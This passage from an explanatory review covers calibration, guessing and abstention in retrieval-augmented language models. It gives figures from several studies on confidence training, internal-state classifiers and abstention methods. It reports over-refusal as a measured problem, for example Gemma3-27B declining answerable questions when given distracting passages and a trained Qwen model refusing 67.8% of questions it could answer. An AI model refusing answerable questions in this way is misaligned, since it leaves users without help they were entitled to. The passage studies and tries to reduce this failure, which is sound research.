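Each rate is the share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer instead of refusing. If a model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% would mean about 24 wrong answers and 16 refusals, while a rate of 4% would mean about 2 wrong answers and 38 refusals. A single rate for each model can't show whether supplied passages encourage guessing, and it measures how often the model guesses, not how confident it is. But all these leading models are thought to use attention, so such large differences between them suggest that attention doesn't make guessing unavoidable.

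Training can also make models too cautious. In Yeh and Li's experiment, the instruction-trained Gemma3-27B often declined questions it could answer when it was given distracting documents, but the base version rarely did. Irrelevant text can therefore make one model guess and another refuse.

### Prompts and training for better calibration

Liu and colleagues wrote three rules for answering from passages. The model should ignore irrelevant passages, rely on its own knowledge if the passages contradict each other, and do the same if no passage helps. They tried putting the rules in the prompt and also trained models to follow them.

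For training, each model wrote 16 replies to every question. In each reply, it judged every passage, then answered and stated its confidence. The researchers discarded replies that misjudged a passage or ignored the rules. From the rest, they kept the reply whose stated confidence was closest to the outcome, which favours high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. This left 1,945 training examples. The table shows the average ECE over four question sets.

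| Model | Ordinary prompt | Rules in the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.411 | 0.314 | 0.266 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.366 | 0.323 | 0.264 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 | 0.388 | 0.344 |

The prompt alone lowered ECE in every model, but in three of the four it made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, the AUC fell from 0.654 to 0.571. Training improved both measures in all four models. It raised accuracy slightly in three of them and lowered it by about 5 points in Llama.

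One example used a question about the home planet of Maggie's father in *The Simpsons*. One passage gave the expected answer, Rigel VII, and two others gave different planets. Before training, Llama's output noted the conflict but gave one of the wrong planets with 80% confidence. After training, its stated confidence was 10%.

Under the first rule, the model should return to its parametric answer when passages conflict, even if that answer is wrong and one of the passages would have corrected it. The training can therefore lower the model's confidence in such an error without making the error less likely.

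Lathkar also tested a prompt that told the model how many of the facts it had received and asked it to express real uncertainty about the rest. The paper reports that this lowered the score after one fact from 0.656 to 0.538. But the first figure comes from Claude Sonnet and the second from GPT-4o, so the difference may have little to do with the prompt. GPT-4o scored 0.564 in a related test on the same measure, which suggests a much smaller effect.

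### Signals from inside the model

A system could also check the evidence before the model writes anything. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal vector at the last token of the prompt whether the documents contained one answer, no answer or conflicting answers. They tested 16 models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters, using invented names so that the models could not answer from memory.

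The classifier's accuracy ranged from 69% to 91%. It wrongly treated missing or conflicting evidence as sufficient in 6 to 14% of all cases. Prompting the models for the same judgement mostly gave accuracy close to the 33% expected from chance, although one prompt for the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b matched the classifier at 82%. In most models, the internal vectors worked better than features based on attention weights, which is further evidence that attention leaves out much of what the model has computed.

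The test may have made conflicts easier to detect than they would be in real search results. The researchers created each conflict by copying the correct document and changing the answer, so only those prompts contained two nearly identical documents. The classifier may have partly learned to recognise this repetition. A simple classifier based on word counts scored only 36%, but it would struggle to detect that two documents were copies.

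Huang and colleagues used internal signals to change the answer itself. Their method raises the probability of words that the attention weights identify as useful, and raises them more when the model is uncertain:

$$P' = P + \alpha H U$$

Here $P$ is the original probability of each token, $H$ is the entropy and $\alpha$ sets the strength. $U$ is each token's share of the useful attention, limited to tokens that the model already ranks highly. Over seven question sets, the method raised Llama2-7B's share of exactly correct answers from 43.1% to 49.9%, but the chat version gained less than one percentage point. The method helps when the model is unsure, but the correction is weak when the model is confidently wrong, because entropy is then low.

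### Learning when to abstain

Training a model to decline uncertain questions doesn't necessarily improve its confidence. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B in several ways, one of which taught it to say "I don't know" to questions it had previously got wrong. When tested with ten unhelpful passages, the model trained this way refused 67.8% of the questions it should have been able to answer, up from 35.5% before training.

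Including unhelpful passages in the training examples worked better. The model learned to answer from memory if it knew the answer and otherwise decline. Unnecessary refusals fell to 27.0%, and the share of responses that were correct answers or proper refusals rose from 29.0% to 62.0%. However, the best Brier score came from a version that had learned to answer every question. When one of the ten passages was helpful, the original model had the highest share of appropriate responses, at 86.3%. The version trained on unhelpful passages reached 78.7%, because it sometimes declined even though a passage contained the answer.

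Zhou and colleagues then added a separate program that compares the model's uncertainty with and without the passages. If the model is confident without the passages and less confident with them, the program can use the answer given without them. It treats refusal as an option only when neither the model's own knowledge nor the passages seem to provide the answer. With the version trained on unhelpful passages, the program raised the share of appropriate responses to 72.9% and lowered unnecessary refusals to 17.6%. The researchers reported this test for prompts with only unhelpful passages, where ignoring the context is safest. If the model is confident in a false belief, the program could use the same rule to reject a passage that corrects that belief.

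Shin and colleagues try to solve a different problem, that a single confidence figure can't distinguish ignorance from conflict. Their method records an amount of evidence, $e_k$, for each of $K$ options and calculates the belief in each option, $b_k$, and the remaining uncertainty, $u$:

$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_k (e_k + 1)$$

With two options and no evidence, each option has a probability of 50% and $u$ is 1. With nine units of evidence for each, the probabilities are still 50%, but $u$ is only 0.1. The first case calls for more information, while in the second the evidence conflicts. The method separately estimates the evidence from the model's memory and from the passages, then measures how much the two conflict.

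The training covers four situations, depending on whether the model knows the answer and whether the passages contain it. The model learns to answer if either source has the answer and to abstain if neither does. When neither does, the training treats even a correct answer as wrong, because the model could only have reached it by luck. To decide what the model knows, Shin and colleagues sample several of its answers without passages and check them against the correct one, so a firmly held false belief counts as something the model does not know. If the passages don't contain the answer either, the model learns to abstain instead of repeating the belief. They report a better balance between answering and abstaining than earlier methods.
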